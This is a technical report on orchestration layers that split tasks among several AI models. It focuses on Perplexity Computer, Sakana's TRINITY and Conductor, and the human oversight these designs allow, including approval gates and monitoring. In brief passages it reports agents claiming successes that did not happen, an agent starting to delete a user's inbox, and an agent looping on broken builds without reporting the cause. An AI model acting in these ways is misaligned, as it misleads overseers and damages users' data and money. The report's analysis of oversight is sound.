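# Orchestration layers that coordinate several frontier AI models: how they work and what human oversight they allow

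## What an orchestration layer does and what human oversight requires

An orchestration layer is software that takes a goal from a person, splits the work into parts, assigns them to AI models and combines the results. The models are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. The most capable general models available at a given time are called frontier models, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others sell access to them. By 2025 developers were building products in which several models work on one task for minutes or hours, searching the web, editing files and running programs. A person who hands over a task to such a product no longer directs each step, so the software's design determines how much of the work she can follow and where she can correct or stop it.

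The following invented task illustrates all the terms. The manager of a small museum wants a new ticketing system. She asks for a comparison of three vendors that applies each one's current prices to last year's ticket sales, which she has in a spreadsheet. She also wants an email to the cheapest vendor asking for a quote.

### One agent's loop

A model alone cannot do this job. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model answers one prompt and stops, has no memory between calls, and can only request a tool, which other software must run. An agent is a model run in a loop, where the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result informs the next choice.

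*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". The software executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final reply. In the museum's case, the first call might fetch a vendor's price page. If the page shows that the price depends on annual volume, the next call might open the spreadsheet to count tickets. An agent differs from a fixed sequence of automated steps because nobody sets the order of these calls in advance.

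The prompt grows with every cycle. As of January 2026, Codex sent the whole conversation again each time, so the total text sent grows with the square of the number of cycles. If each cycle adds 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), forty cycles send 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 820,000 tokens. When the beginning of the prompt stays the same, OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation, so the computation needed to run the model grows roughly linearly. The prompt must also fit within the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. As a conversation approaches this limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which can lose details.

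Agents that run commands can do damage, so builders commonly put them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what their actions can affect. *Building Multi-Agent Systems (Part 3)* (2026), a practitioner's account, reports that nearly every serious agent now gets its own temporary virtual machine. Each product's sandbox should be checked closely because it may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covered only Codex's own tool for running commands, and tools from other suppliers had to enforce their own limits. The museum's spreadsheet calculation could run safely inside such a sandbox, but the email would leave it.

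### What "harness" means

Engineers call the software around the model a harness, but they do not agree on where it begins and ends. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word from software testing, where it means the scripts that run code under observation, to machine learning, where it often means a program that scores a model on set tasks. The word's use for agents is newer and unsettled. Hugging Face separates the harness, which calls the model and handles its tool calls, from the "scaffolding" of instructions and tool descriptions, but concedes that for many products the word covers everything except the model. Anthropic uses the broader sense in its 2026 glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code, where Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

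This report uses "harness" in the broad sense, which suits a comparison of products better because a person overseeing an agent deals with all of this software at once. A harness is all the software around one or more models that lets them act: instructions, tools, memory, execution environment, limits and logs. The orchestration layer is the part of the harness that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The orchestrator is the model or program that makes those decisions. Macedo reserves "orchestrator" for a pipeline that always runs the same steps in the same order. This report uses the wider meaning because the plan for the museum's task may have to change if a price page shows something unexpected.

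### How an orchestrator divides the work

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one orchestration layer in detail, the Research feature of its Claude assistant as of June 2025. A lead agent first made a plan and saved it outside the conversation, so that the plan would not be lost if the context exceeded 200,000 tokens and the system cut it off. For the museum, a plan might have four parts: one for each vendor and one to total last year's sales.

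The orchestrator then starts a separate agent, called a subagent, for each part, with its own instructions and context. Anthropic found that each subagent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Short instructions failed. For example, when the lead agent asked only for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Early versions also started 50 subagents for simple queries, so Anthropic added effort rules to the lead agent's prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. The museum's request would fall in the middle category, with 2 to 4 subagents.

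Each of the four subagents runs its own loop, at the same time as the others if the software allows it. One may read thirty web pages and return only a paragraph to the orchestrator. A subagent runs on a worker model, which carries out an assigned part of the task but does not direct the whole. Routing means choosing which model handles a given part or a whole request.

Some systems have another agent check the results before the orchestrator merges them. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a verifier with no criteria beyond "is this good?" will approve whatever it receives. A useful check for the museum would recompute each annual cost and confirm that every price appears on the vendor's page. After merging the findings, the orchestrator decides whether it needs another round. It also needs a rule for stopping, because one agent can keep producing work that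 another keeps rejecting. Anthropic recommends a maximum number of rounds, after which the system returns its best attempt with caveats or asks a person to step in.

### Why split a task, and what it costs

The first reason to split work among agents is that a model's context window is limited. Irrelevant material can degrade a model's answers long before the window is full. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, gives the example of a customer-support agent that has to look up an order. A subagent can read more than 2,000 tokens of order history and pass on the 50 to 100 that matter. Each agent can also have its own smaller set of tools, which helps because a model offered twenty or more tools struggles to pick the right one.

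The main benefit of using several agents is thoroughness rather than speed. Anthropic reported in 2025 that parallel work had cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries, but said in its 2026 article that systems of several agents often take longer overall than a single agent. These claims are compatible because the first compares parallel searching with the same kind of searching done in sequence, while the second takes into account that several agents do far more work in total.

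Models also differ in strength and price. The version of the 2025 Research system that Anthropic tested used Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 for searching. The same reasoning supports combining models from different companies if one writes better code and another reads images better.

However, a system of several agents costs more to run than a single agent because it uses more tokens. Anthropic's 2025 figures show that a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a system of several agents about 15 times as many, or nearly 4 times as many as the single agent. Anthropic later gave a range of 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. These are internal measurements, but Anthropic sells tokens, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the figures or to advise customers to start with one agent, as it does. The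 extra tokens come from copying context to each agent, messages between agents, and summaries.

Summaries also lose information. Suppose the subagent studying the museum's second vendor learns that a card processor will soon raise its fees, and the third vendor uses the same processor. The finding reaches the third vendor's assessment only if the summary includes it and the orchestrator notices the connection. Coordination also uses tokens. In an Anthropic experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. For such reasons, Anthropic advises dividing work by the context each part needs rather than by job title, so the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests. Whether dividing the work improves the answers is a separate question that needs controlled tests, and Anthropic attributed the success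 of its Research system mainly to using more tokens.

### Routers, one-company harnesses and layers across companies

A router picks one model for each request and sends it the request. If the manager's message went to a router, a single model would receive the whole task, and there would be nothing to merge. Routing can also be one component of an orchestration layer. *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) lists it as one, alongside starting subagents.

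A harness around one company's models may contain a complete orchestration layer. Anthropic's Research system planned the work, delegated parts of it and merged the results, using only Claude models. Hugging Face described Claude Code and Codex, as of May 2026, as tightly coupled to their makers' models, and contrasted them with harnesses such as Hermes Agent that let the user plug in any model. A harness that accepts any model does not necessarily coordinate several, because the user may run one model for the entire job.

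An orchestration layer that spans companies assigns parts of the same task to models from different firms and merges the results, as the search company Perplexity's product Computer does. Each model then runs outside the harness in which its maker trained it, with uncertain effects. Osmani relays a finding from other developers that on Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, Claude Opus 4.6 scored far lower inside Claude Code than inside a custom harness. The harness a model was trained in is evidently not always its best one, and a comparison between two products can reflect their harnesses as much as their models. Bolin lists changing models in mid-conversation among the events that prevent Codex from reusing earlier computation. Giving each model a subagent with its own context avoids this problem.

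### Four abilities that make up oversight

Human oversight is a person's ability to see what an agent does, understand it, change or stop it, and repair the result. A product can provide one of these abilities without the others.

To see what an agent did, a person needs its trace, the recorded sequence of its messages, tool calls and results. When users complained that Anthropic's research agents missed obvious information, the developers could not tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor source or a failed tool until they added full tracing. The museum's task would produce five traces, one for the orchestrator and one for each subagent, and an interface that displays only the orchestrator's would omit most of the agents' reading. Even a full trace does not show everything. Bolin shows that Codex receives the model's reasoning as a short summary plus an encrypted block, so the user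 can read only the summary.

The manager needs more than access to the record to understand what the agent did. She has to work out from perhaps fifty tool calls why the second vendor came out cheapest and whether the agent used the right volume band. She cannot rely on the agent's account, because agents sometimes report a success that did not happen. A second run may not explain the first either, since Anthropic found that agents made different decisions between runs with identical prompts.

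A person can intervene in ways that range from typing a correction mid-task to stopping the work completely. They can also take over the agent's browser or desktop, for instance to log in to a vendor's site without giving the agent a password, and then hand control back. Intervening can be simple with one agent, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* tells users that they can interrupt at any point. It is more complicated when agents delegate. In the 2025 Research system, the lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish and could not steer them meanwhile, so a correction addressed to the lead agent would presumably have had to wait too. Anthropic's glossary describes agent teams, a later, experimental arrangement in Claude Code in which the user can address any member directly. Ordinary subagents in Claude Code report only to the agent that started them.

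Repairing means restoring what an agent has damaged. Claude Code saves the state of files before each edit, and the user can rewind to an earlier point. But rewinding does not reverse a change that a shell command made to a file, unless the agent had already edited that file with its editing tools. Rewinding also cannot recall a sent email, so if the museum's request for a quote goes to the wrong vendor, the museum can only send a second email to apologize.

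### Approval, monitoring and review

A person can exercise these abilities before an action, during the run or after it. An approval gate is software that makes the agent wait for a person's consent before it acts. An instruction such as "ask me before you email anyone" is not a gate, because the manager depends on the model to comply. Under Macedo's test, a control mechanism counts only if it works whether or not the model cooperates. A gate can also cover a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads and searches, then presents its proposed changes for approval before it edits anything.

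Monitoring lets the agent act while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong. The agent doesn't have to wait, but monitoring works only if the person notices an error before the damage is done. Review happens after the run, when the person has the finished work and the complete trace. She can still correct a wrong figure in the comparison at that point, but the email has already been sent.

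It is therefore sensible for the museum's manager to approve each email before it is sent and to review the rest of the work. If she had to approve every tool call, four subagents running at once would send her 40 to 60 requests under Anthropic's rule of 10 to 15 calls per subagent, most of them to open a web page. Product makers have begun to hand such decisions to software. According to Anthropic's glossary, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in an "auto mode", in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. The user is still asked about any action for which she has set an explicit rule, so the manager would have to set a rule for sending email before the run begins.

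## Perplexity Computer: assigning parts of a task to different companies' models

Perplexity launched Computer on 25 February 2026, with models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and others. VentureBeat reported at the launch that the product coordinated 19 models and that only subscribers to Max, Perplexity's $200-a-month plan, could use it. Perplexity opened it to subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan on 13 March, according to a changelog entry quoted by Zieminski (2026), who writes independent guides to the product. Perplexity now also offers an enterprise version, and since October 2026 Mac owners can run the entire system on their own machines.

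### From a stated outcome to a finished file

Perplexity's *What is Computer?*, a help page, gives an example close to the museum manager's request, in which Computer is asked to research the user's top five competitors, compare their pricing, create a slide deck and email it to the team. Computer runs web searches in parallel, builds a comparison table, generates the slides and sends them from the user's Gmail account. It does all this in one session, and the user does nothing between steps.

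For such requests, Perplexity lists subagents for market research, financial analysis and news monitoring, along with coordination agents that handle handoffs between them. The help page doesn't explain how Computer decides how many subagents to use. In *Computer for Enterprise*, Perplexity's help article for business customers, Morales explains that each step draws on a Skill, Perplexity's term for a reusable set of instructions for one kind of work. Teams can write their own Skills, so a company can specify how it wants pricing comparisons done, for example, before any task begins.

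Computer then picks a model for each part and starts the work in a cloud sandbox. Each task session gets its own container, with a separate filesystem and browser. *Perplexity Computer*, pablordoricaw's unofficial attempt to reverse-engineer the product, describes the agents as sharing results through a common filesystem. If that is right, a research subagent can save every price it found to a file, and the agent making the slides can read them there instead of relying on a summary. The second agent would still miss any price the summary left out if it didn't open the file.

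When Computer runs into a problem, it creates further subagents to solve it, Techzine reports. If one competitor's price page fails to load, for example, a new subagent might search for the prices elsewhere or write a program to extract them. The user pays for each attempt, even if none of them works.

It is much less clear when Computer will stop and ask. Perplexity told reporters that it checks in only when it needs the user's input, which does not specify what counts as needing it. *Introducing Perplexity Computer* (Flynn, 2026), a guide for companies considering a pilot, describes approvals for sensitive actions and a way to shut the agent down. But in Perplexity's own example, Computer emails a whole team with no approval step, and the help page does not list the actions that would trigger one. The museum's manager should therefore first test whether Computer waits for consent by asking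 it to send her a harmless message.

The user may well not be watching when the question comes up. Computer can run on a schedule or start when a condition is met, such as a change in a flight's status. Even ordinary sessions are long. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions in Computer and Perplexity's search product that began with nearly identical queries. Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, against 33 seconds for search, or about 47 times as long. The data are Perplexity's own, and one of the researchers, Jerry Ma, is the company's deputy chief technology officer. The comparison measures how long a person can leave the system working, not the quality of the work.

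### What the sandbox protects

At the launch, Perplexity presented the cloud sandbox as its main safety advantage. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine, had gone viral that month, and Summer Yue, a security researcher at Meta, had just described running to her computer to stop OpenClaw from deleting her inbox. Goldman (2026) reported in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* that Computer kept its work in the cloud. Perplexity said that agents with local access were like malware.

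The argument holds for files on a laptop but not for Yue's inbox. Computer connects to Gmail, Outlook, Slack, GitHub and hundreds of other services, and an agent with permission to manage email can damage a mailbox as easily from a cloud sandbox as from a local computer. Morales's assurance that code execution and browsing carry no risk to resources outside the sandbox can't extend to connectors, which exist to act on those resources. Administrators can switch off individual connectors, which addresses this risk more directly than the sandbox does.

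Perplexity also softened its position on local access. According to Punto Informatico's *Perplexity Hybrid Compute*, it released Personal Computer, a version that works on the user's Mac, in mid-April, less than two months after the launch.

### The models and who chooses them

VentureBeat gave these assignments for February 2026:

| Work | Model at launch | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
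| Deep research | Gemini | Google |
| Long-context recall and broad web search | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI |
| Lightweight tasks where speed matters | Grok | xAI |
| Images | Nano Banana | Google |
| Video | Veo 3.1 | Google |

The table covers six of the 19 models. Perplexity used an existing general model as its orchestrator, whereas the company Sakana AI trained a model, Fugu, specifically for that role. Techzine reports that Gemini also created subagents, so models from two companies may have shared the orchestrator's job.

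This roster is out of date. Around May, *Perplexity Hub* (Zieminski, 2026) named Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among more than 19 models. In September, Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI* gave Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as examples of the cloud models. Neither source gives a full list of roles, and Perplexity's main help page for Computer names no models. OpenAI's *Perplexity trusts GPT-6 Astra with end-to-end systems*, from 14 September, describes Perplexity's internal work with OpenAI's newest model, but customers can't infer from this whether Computer assigns that model to their tasks.

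Sources disagree on whether users can choose which models Computer uses. At launch, VentureBeat and Techzine reported that users could assign subtasks to particular models, and Techzine gave managing token budgets as one reason to do so. In June, Flynn wrote that users do not select models. He may have been describing the default, in which Computer chooses automatically, or the control may have changed. In the hybrid mode released in September, users choose models before the work begins. Enterprise administrators can restrict the models available to their organization, and Computer then chooses only among those.

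### Do models specialize?

Perplexity justifies this design by arguing that models are becoming better at different things. CIO Dive quotes the company as saying that research calls for a model optimized for accuracy and retrieval, while coding calls for one trained on large amounts of production code. If so, customers who use only one company's models get weaker results on some tasks.

Testing the claim that models specialize requires a definition of specialization. Two models specialize if which one is better depends on the task, for example if model A is better at coding and model B is better at writing. If A is better at both, B may still be worth using because it is cheaper or faster, but that isn't specialization.

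At a press briefing, Perplexity's executives said that two models handled more than 90% of their enterprise customers' tasks in January 2025, but by December no single model handled more than 25%. The top two models' combined share so fell from over 90% to at most 50%, and by December the work must have been spread over at least four models.

Usage shares don't measure q, however. The executives said that improvements in Perplexity's routing had caused part of the shift. If Perplexity routes writing to Gemini because it believes Gemini writes better, the usage data will show Gemini getting the writing whether or not the belief is true. Price can have the same effect. If model A scores 90 on coding and 85 on writing, while model B scores 80 and 84 at a fifth of the price, there is no specialization, because A is better at both, but a sensible router would still send most writing to B.

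The supply of models also grew. Executives counted a new frontier model every 17.5 days in 2025, or about 21 in the year. With more models available, usage would probably have spread out even if they all had the same strengths. If Perplexity counted successive versions of Claude or GPT as separate models, customers moving between versions would also have added to the apparent variety.

Data on users' own choices are somewhat better evidence. Data Phoenix reports Perplexity's finding that in December 2025 users favored Gemini Flash for visual outputs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for coding, and did most of their medical research with GPT-5.1. These users presumably had some experience of what worked, but they had also heard that Claude was good at code, and people can keep choosing a model for its reputation long after another has caught up.

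The launch roster supports a narrower version of the thesis. Perplexity assigned image and video generation to models built for those media, and used Grok for tasks where speed mattered. Few people would dispute either choice. The thesis is contested for large language models, and there Perplexity used one general model, Opus 4.6, for both orchestration and coding.

Perplexity's statements since then are mixed on whether models are specializing. Ma (2026), in *The Computer, Reinvented*, a set of slides for a World Intellectual Property Organization event in April, describes models as converging in intelligence while becoming more specialized. Both can be true if models become more alike in overall ability while their results on individual tasks diverge. But according to OpenAI's September account, Perplexity uses one model, GPT-6 Astra, to write communications, change software and monitor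 production systems. In February, a Perplexity executive had praised Opus 4.6 for coding but called it "a terrible writer". OpenAI published its account to promote Astra, and Perplexity surely uses other models too. Even so, Astra does both jobs well enough for Perplexity's own staff, which weakens the claim that writing and coding need different models.

Specialization among frontier language models remains plausible, but the drop from 90% to 25% is weak evidence for it. Better evidence would come from giving the same tasks to each model and having people judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

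### Which companies receive the data

A model can only work on text that reaches the servers where it runs. If Computer assigns part of the museum's task to Gemini, the instructions for that part and any spreadsheet figures the orchestrator includes must be sent to Google or to a cloud company that hosts Gemini. The sandbox isolates the agents' code and browser, but it cannot block this transfer without stopping the model from working.

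Morales writes that data stay within the sandbox and that Perplexity never trains its own models on an organization's data. He does not name the outside companies whose models process the data or say how long they may keep it. Perplexity's administrator guide to credits refers readers to the company's Trust Center for security information, and a business customer could look there for a list of suppliers. Such a list would show which companies might receive data, but not which of them received a particular set of data, such as last year's ticket sales.

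Computer also uses Chinese developers' open models, whose weights anyone can download. Perplexity's executives told reporters that the company runs these models in its own US data centers, after training them further to improve accuracy and remove what the executives called state propaganda. If so, the developers don't receive users' files, though a user who learned that a Chinese model had handled her file could wrongly assume that the file went to its developer.

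Computer's memory stores context and preferences across sessions, so a detail that the user gave in March could enter a prompt to a different company's model in June if the roster has changed. An administrator who wants to limit which companies receive user information has to restrict the available models in advance.

### What users and administrators can find out afterwards

For each task, an individual user can open a menu that, according to Perplexity, shows the credits spent and the type of usage (text, image, video or audio). The manager could learn from this menu that a video used up most of her credits, but not whether Claude or Gemini had compared the vendors. If a result is wrong, she can't tell whether to avoid a certain model next time or write a better request. Perplexity has since built Teammates, which lets people watch an agent's desktop, but the screen may not show which model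 the agent is using.

Perplexity's *Audit Logs* describes records that administrators of larger organizations can also receive, sent in real time to a web address that the customer sets up. Each record includes the time, the user's email and IP address, and the type of event. The record of a search answer also includes the full answer, the model that wrote it, and a session identifier that links it to the question.

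It is unclear how far this covers Computer. Morales states that the logs capture all Computer activity, including task execution, connector usage and credit consumption. But Perplexity's published list of event types has no entry for Computer, and its one entry for agents covers actions by the agent in Comet, Perplexity's browser. The list may be out of date. Still, a company that needs to know which model handled which subtask should run a test task and read the resulting records before relying on them, because a log with one model name per answer would not show how several models shared a task.

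Only organizations with at least 50 seats, or at least one user on the most expensive enterprise plan, get audit logs. If a customer sends the logs to Slack, Perplexity cuts each metadata value to 500 characters, which would remove most of a long answer.

### Keeping part or all of the work on a Mac

On 1 September 2026 Perplexity released Hybrid Compute, which splits a task between cloud models and a smaller model on the user's Mac. According to Cult of Mac, a large cloud model plans the work and does the web research, and when the system detects sensitive information, it moves that part of the task to the Mac. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, checks for names, addresses, account numbers and similar details. Perplexity has published a classifier of this kind, *pplx-pii-masking-MLX*, which has about 600 million parameters and is small enough to run on a laptop.

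Punto Informatico reports that before the system sends information from a protected file to the cloud, it can mask the sensitive details, keep them on the Mac, refuse the action or ask for consent. It treats passwords, payment card numbers and identity documents most strictly. The user sees which files the classifier proposes to protect, adds any it missed and then chooses the models, with Google's Gemma and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen as the local options at release.

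That review is an approval gate for data, and the museum would need it. A classifier that looks for personal details could let through a spreadsheet of monthly ticket sales, since it may contain no names or account numbers. The manager might still not want the figures shared outside the museum while she negotiates with vendors.

Local processing usually lowers the quality of results. When Engadget asked whether Perplexity had compared hybrid results with those from cloud models alone, Jon Staff, who oversees the company's Mac products, replied that a result produced entirely by frontier models would almost always be better. He argued that some users care more about privacy or price, and Perplexity does not charge for tokens that a local model generates. This reason for combining models differs from the one Perplexity gave in February, because here the user accepts a weaker model for part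 of the work to keep certain data on their own computer.

In October Perplexity began letting users run everything on the Mac, including the harness and the orchestrator. Engadget's *Perplexity makes it easier to run AI workflows* reports that this requires a recent Mac with at least 36 GB of memory and runs on Qwen 3.6 or Perplexity's own variant of it. If the local model performs poorly, the user can authorize a call to one of more than 15 frontier models. A user can keep a whole task away from outside model providers by never authorizing such a call. If she does authorize one, she again needs to know what text is sent with it.

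### Credits, spending limits and failed runs

Users pay for Computer in credits, and 100 credits cost $1. Perplexity estimates that a multi-step report uses 350 to 950 credits ($3.50 to $9.50), and a branded slide deck with market analysis uses 875 to 2,275. It estimates 2,400 to 9,800 for the largest projects, so one project could use nearly all of the 10,000 monthly credits included in the Max plan. These estimates are rough, and the page that lists them gives two different ranges for a light task, 15 to 70 credits in the opening summary and 100 to 350 in the table.

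Automatic purchase of more credits is off by default. Max accounts also have a monthly cap on credit charges, which is $200 unless the user raises it, to a maximum of $5,000. When credits run out or charges reach the cap, Perplexity pauses running tasks and saves the work. A task that paused for lack of credits resumes automatically when new credits arrive, including those from the monthly renewal. A user who decides during the pause that the task was a mistake would need to cancel it before then.

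These limits apply to the account, and the page doesn't mention a limit for a single task. Perplexity promises that tasks pause when credits run out, but contradicts this in its explanation of negative balances, which says that a task already running may continue until it finishes. For enterprise customers, Perplexity may invoice the organization for its members' negative balances.

Independent users describe Perplexity Computer as capable but say it can quickly become expensive. Zieminski found that its accuracy and speed consistently exceeded her expectations. But in *I Tested Perplexity Computer Hard. Here’s How I’d Save Credits Now*, she called it one of the easiest ways to spend a lot of money and warned about costly loops.

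*Perplexity Computer Cost* (2026), a software vendor's article, relays one reviewer's account of such a loop. A software component in the sandbox had failed without showing an error. The agent kept producing broken builds of the reviewer's program, spending credits on each one, and never reported the cause. It had spent 10,000 credits, worth $100 at the current price, by the time the reviewer found the fault and fixed it by hand. After that the agent performed well. The story is second-hand and concerns a single run, but it shows how persistence, useful when a web page fails to load, becomes a liability when the agent has misunderstood the problem.

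According to the article, early users advise watching unfamiliar tasks in real time and stepping in when the agent seems stuck. This removes much of the convenience of having the work done in the background. Perplexity also does not refund credits already used by a task that the user stops. It does refund tasks that failed because of a sandbox error on its side, so a user in a case like the reviewer's would have to show that the sandbox, not the agent's code, was at fault.

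## Sakana Fugu: training a model to direct other models

The Japanese company Sakana AI trains models specifically to be orchestrators, whereas Perplexity uses a general model. Sakana's researchers give an orchestrator problems with known answers, let it assign the work to other companies' models, and adjust it to make the assignments that led to correct answers more likely. The orchestrator can learn from these results that one model debugs better than another, without anyone writing a rule for it.

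In 2025, researchers at Sakana AI published two systems that direct other models, TRINITY and the Conductor. The company's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (June 2026) describes a product that builds on both. A customer sends Fugu a request as she would to a single model, and Fugu calls other models behind the scenes. This makes Fugu simple to use but limits how much of the work she can inspect.

### TRINITY: a model and a role at each turn

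*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls its orchestrator a coordinator. The coordinator's pool has seven workers: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and three smaller open models, one of which counts twice because it can run with or without extended reasoning.

A run proceeds in turns. Before turn k, the transcript holds the user's question and the replies from the k − 1 turns so far. The coordinator reads the transcript and picks a model, A_k, and a role for it, R_k. The software sends A_k the transcript with a prompt for that role, lightly processes the reply and appends it to the transcript. There are three roles:

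- A Thinker plans, breaks the problem up or criticizes a partial solution.
- A Worker does the calculation or writes the code.
- A Verifier judges whether the solution is correct and complete, and answers ACCEPT or REVISE.

The run ends when a Verifier accepts the result or when it reaches a turn limit, which was five in the main tests. The Verifier is one of the same seven models and has no answer key, so it can accept a wrong answer. A run that reaches the limit returns its last result anyway, so a user who sees only the answer can't tell whether a Verifier accepted it.

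The coordinator is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the smallest model it directs has 27 billion. When a language model processes text, it computes hidden states, which are lists of numbers that represent the text. The coordinator's hidden state has 1,024 numbers. Xu and colleagues added a layer that turns these into ten scores, seven for the models and three for the roles, which requires 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 weights. They also adjusted 9,216 scaling factors inside the coordinator, so training changed only 19,456 numbers in total. The coordinator can still generate text, but the system discards it and uses only the scores.

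### Training by trial and selection

Each training run receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training aims to find the weights that give the highest average reward. But a run may include five choices of model and five of role, and the reward does not show which of them helped.

The usual approach is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that earned a reward. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates how to change each parameter separately. Xu and colleagues argue that one parameter among thousands has so little effect on a right-or-wrong result that the estimate is mostly noise.

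They used an evolutionary method called sep-CMA-ES instead. It starts from one setting of the weights and creates about 32 random variants. It tries each variant in 16 complete runs, then averages the best variants, giving more weight to the higher scorers, to form the next starting point. One round takes 32 × 16 = 512 runs, each with up to five model calls. The method also adjusts how widely it varies each parameter. The full version tracks how every pair of parameters varies together, which for 10,000 parameters means about 50 million pairs. The "sep" version treats the parameters separately, which works here because they interact only weakly.

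With comparable budgets, the evolutionary method reached 61.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, while REINFORCE reached 25.3% and random search 37.4%. Training on labeled examples of the best model for each question reached 59.2%, but labeling a single choice per question took 147,000 queries to the workers. The researchers estimate that labeling full five-turn runs, with roles, would take about 87 billion queries.

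TRINITY averaged 70.4 across four benchmarks in programming, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The average fell to 67.0 without roles and to 66.0 with roles but only GPT-5 as a worker, so choosing roles and choosing among models both helped. When Gemini 2.5 Pro coordinated the seven models with instructions but no training, the average was 53.8, lower than the 63.0 that sending every turn to Gemini would have given.

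In these tests, the workers answered questions from their own knowledge and reasoning. TRINITY's workers could plan to use a tool but could not use one, so the system could not have looked up the museum's ticketing vendors.

### The Conductor: writing the instructions as well

TRINITY's coordinator chooses which model works next and in what role, but it doesn't write the rest of the instructions. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, trained to write the instructions too. This model plans the whole workflow in advance, with up to five steps. For each step it writes a subtask in plain language, names the worker by number, and gives an access list that determines which earlier results the worker can see. In the main version, each worker sees either all the earlier results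 or none. A version that could select individual results did no better overall.

One example from the paper is a word problem. Tickets cost $20. Susan buys four with a 25% discount, Pam buys five with a 30% discount, and the question is how much more Pam pays. The Conductor produced this plan:

| Step | Worker | Subtask | Earlier results it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 1 | Calculate the cost of 4 tickets at a 25% discount | None |
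| 2 | Model 2 | Calculate the cost of 5 tickets at a 30% discount | None |
| 3 | Model 3 | Determine the difference between the two costs | All |

If the workers calculate correctly, the first returns $60 and the second $70, and the third subtracts to get $10. The first two steps don't depend on each other, so the second worker doesn't need to see the first result. Neither subtask mentions the $20 price, so the workers presumably receive the user's question as well. A single model could easily solve this problem, but the same structure lets two workers attempt a hard question independently before a third compares their answers.

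The Conductor learned from 960 problems with known answers. A plan that the software could not parse earned 0, a readable plan that led to a wrong answer earned 0.5, and a readable plan that led to a correct answer earned 1. For each question, the Conductor wrote 64 plans, and the software ran them. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compared each plan's reward with those of the other 63:

advantage = (the plan's reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

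If half the plans earn 1 and half earn 0.5, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25. Each correct plan then has an advantage of +1 and each wrong plan −1, so training makes plans like the correct ones more likely and plans like the wrong ones less likely. The reward doesn't depend on cost, privacy or whether a person could follow the plan. Even so, the trained Conductor used only about three steps on average, fewer for simple questions and more for difficult programming problems.

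A customer may not want to use every worker, for example because her employer has no contract with one of the companies. Nielsen and colleagues therefore trained the Conductor further with a random subset of the pool for each question, so it could not rely on any one model being available. When restricted to open models, the retrained version still beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% in tests with short output limits. With only the three closed models, it did as well as before.

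### What the training added

The Conductor's results make it possible to separate several reasons why it might beat a single model. The following scores are for a mathematics competition (AIME 2025), a programming benchmark with many library calls (BigCodeBench) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond):

| System | AIME 2025 | BigCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 90.8 | 32.8 | 82.3 |
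| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 78.3 | 37.5 | 84.8 |
| Conductor, every worker GPT-5 | 93.3 | 33.5 | 82.6 |
| Conductor, mixed workers | 93.3 | 37.9 | 87.5 |

In mathematics, the Conductor did equally well with GPT-5 in every position, so mixing models added nothing. The improvement over GPT-5 alone was less than one question on a 30-question test. On BigCodeBench, the mixed pool clearly beat the all-GPT-5 pool, but using Gemini alone would have captured nearly all of that gain. The science questions provide the strongest evidence for combining models, since the mixed pool beat both the all-GPT-5 pool and Gemini alone by several questions out of 198.

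Nielsen and colleagues also gave the Conductor's instructions to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training them for the role, and let each direct the three strongest workers. Over four benchmarks, GPT-5 averaged 70.0, Gemini 71.6 and the Conductor 75.6, so the small trained model orchestrated better than much larger models that weren't trained for the role. But more than four-fifths of its lead over Gemini came from LiveCodeBench, and the team had trained the Conductor on earlier problems from that benchmark. On the science questions, which were new to the Conductor, Gemini did just as well.

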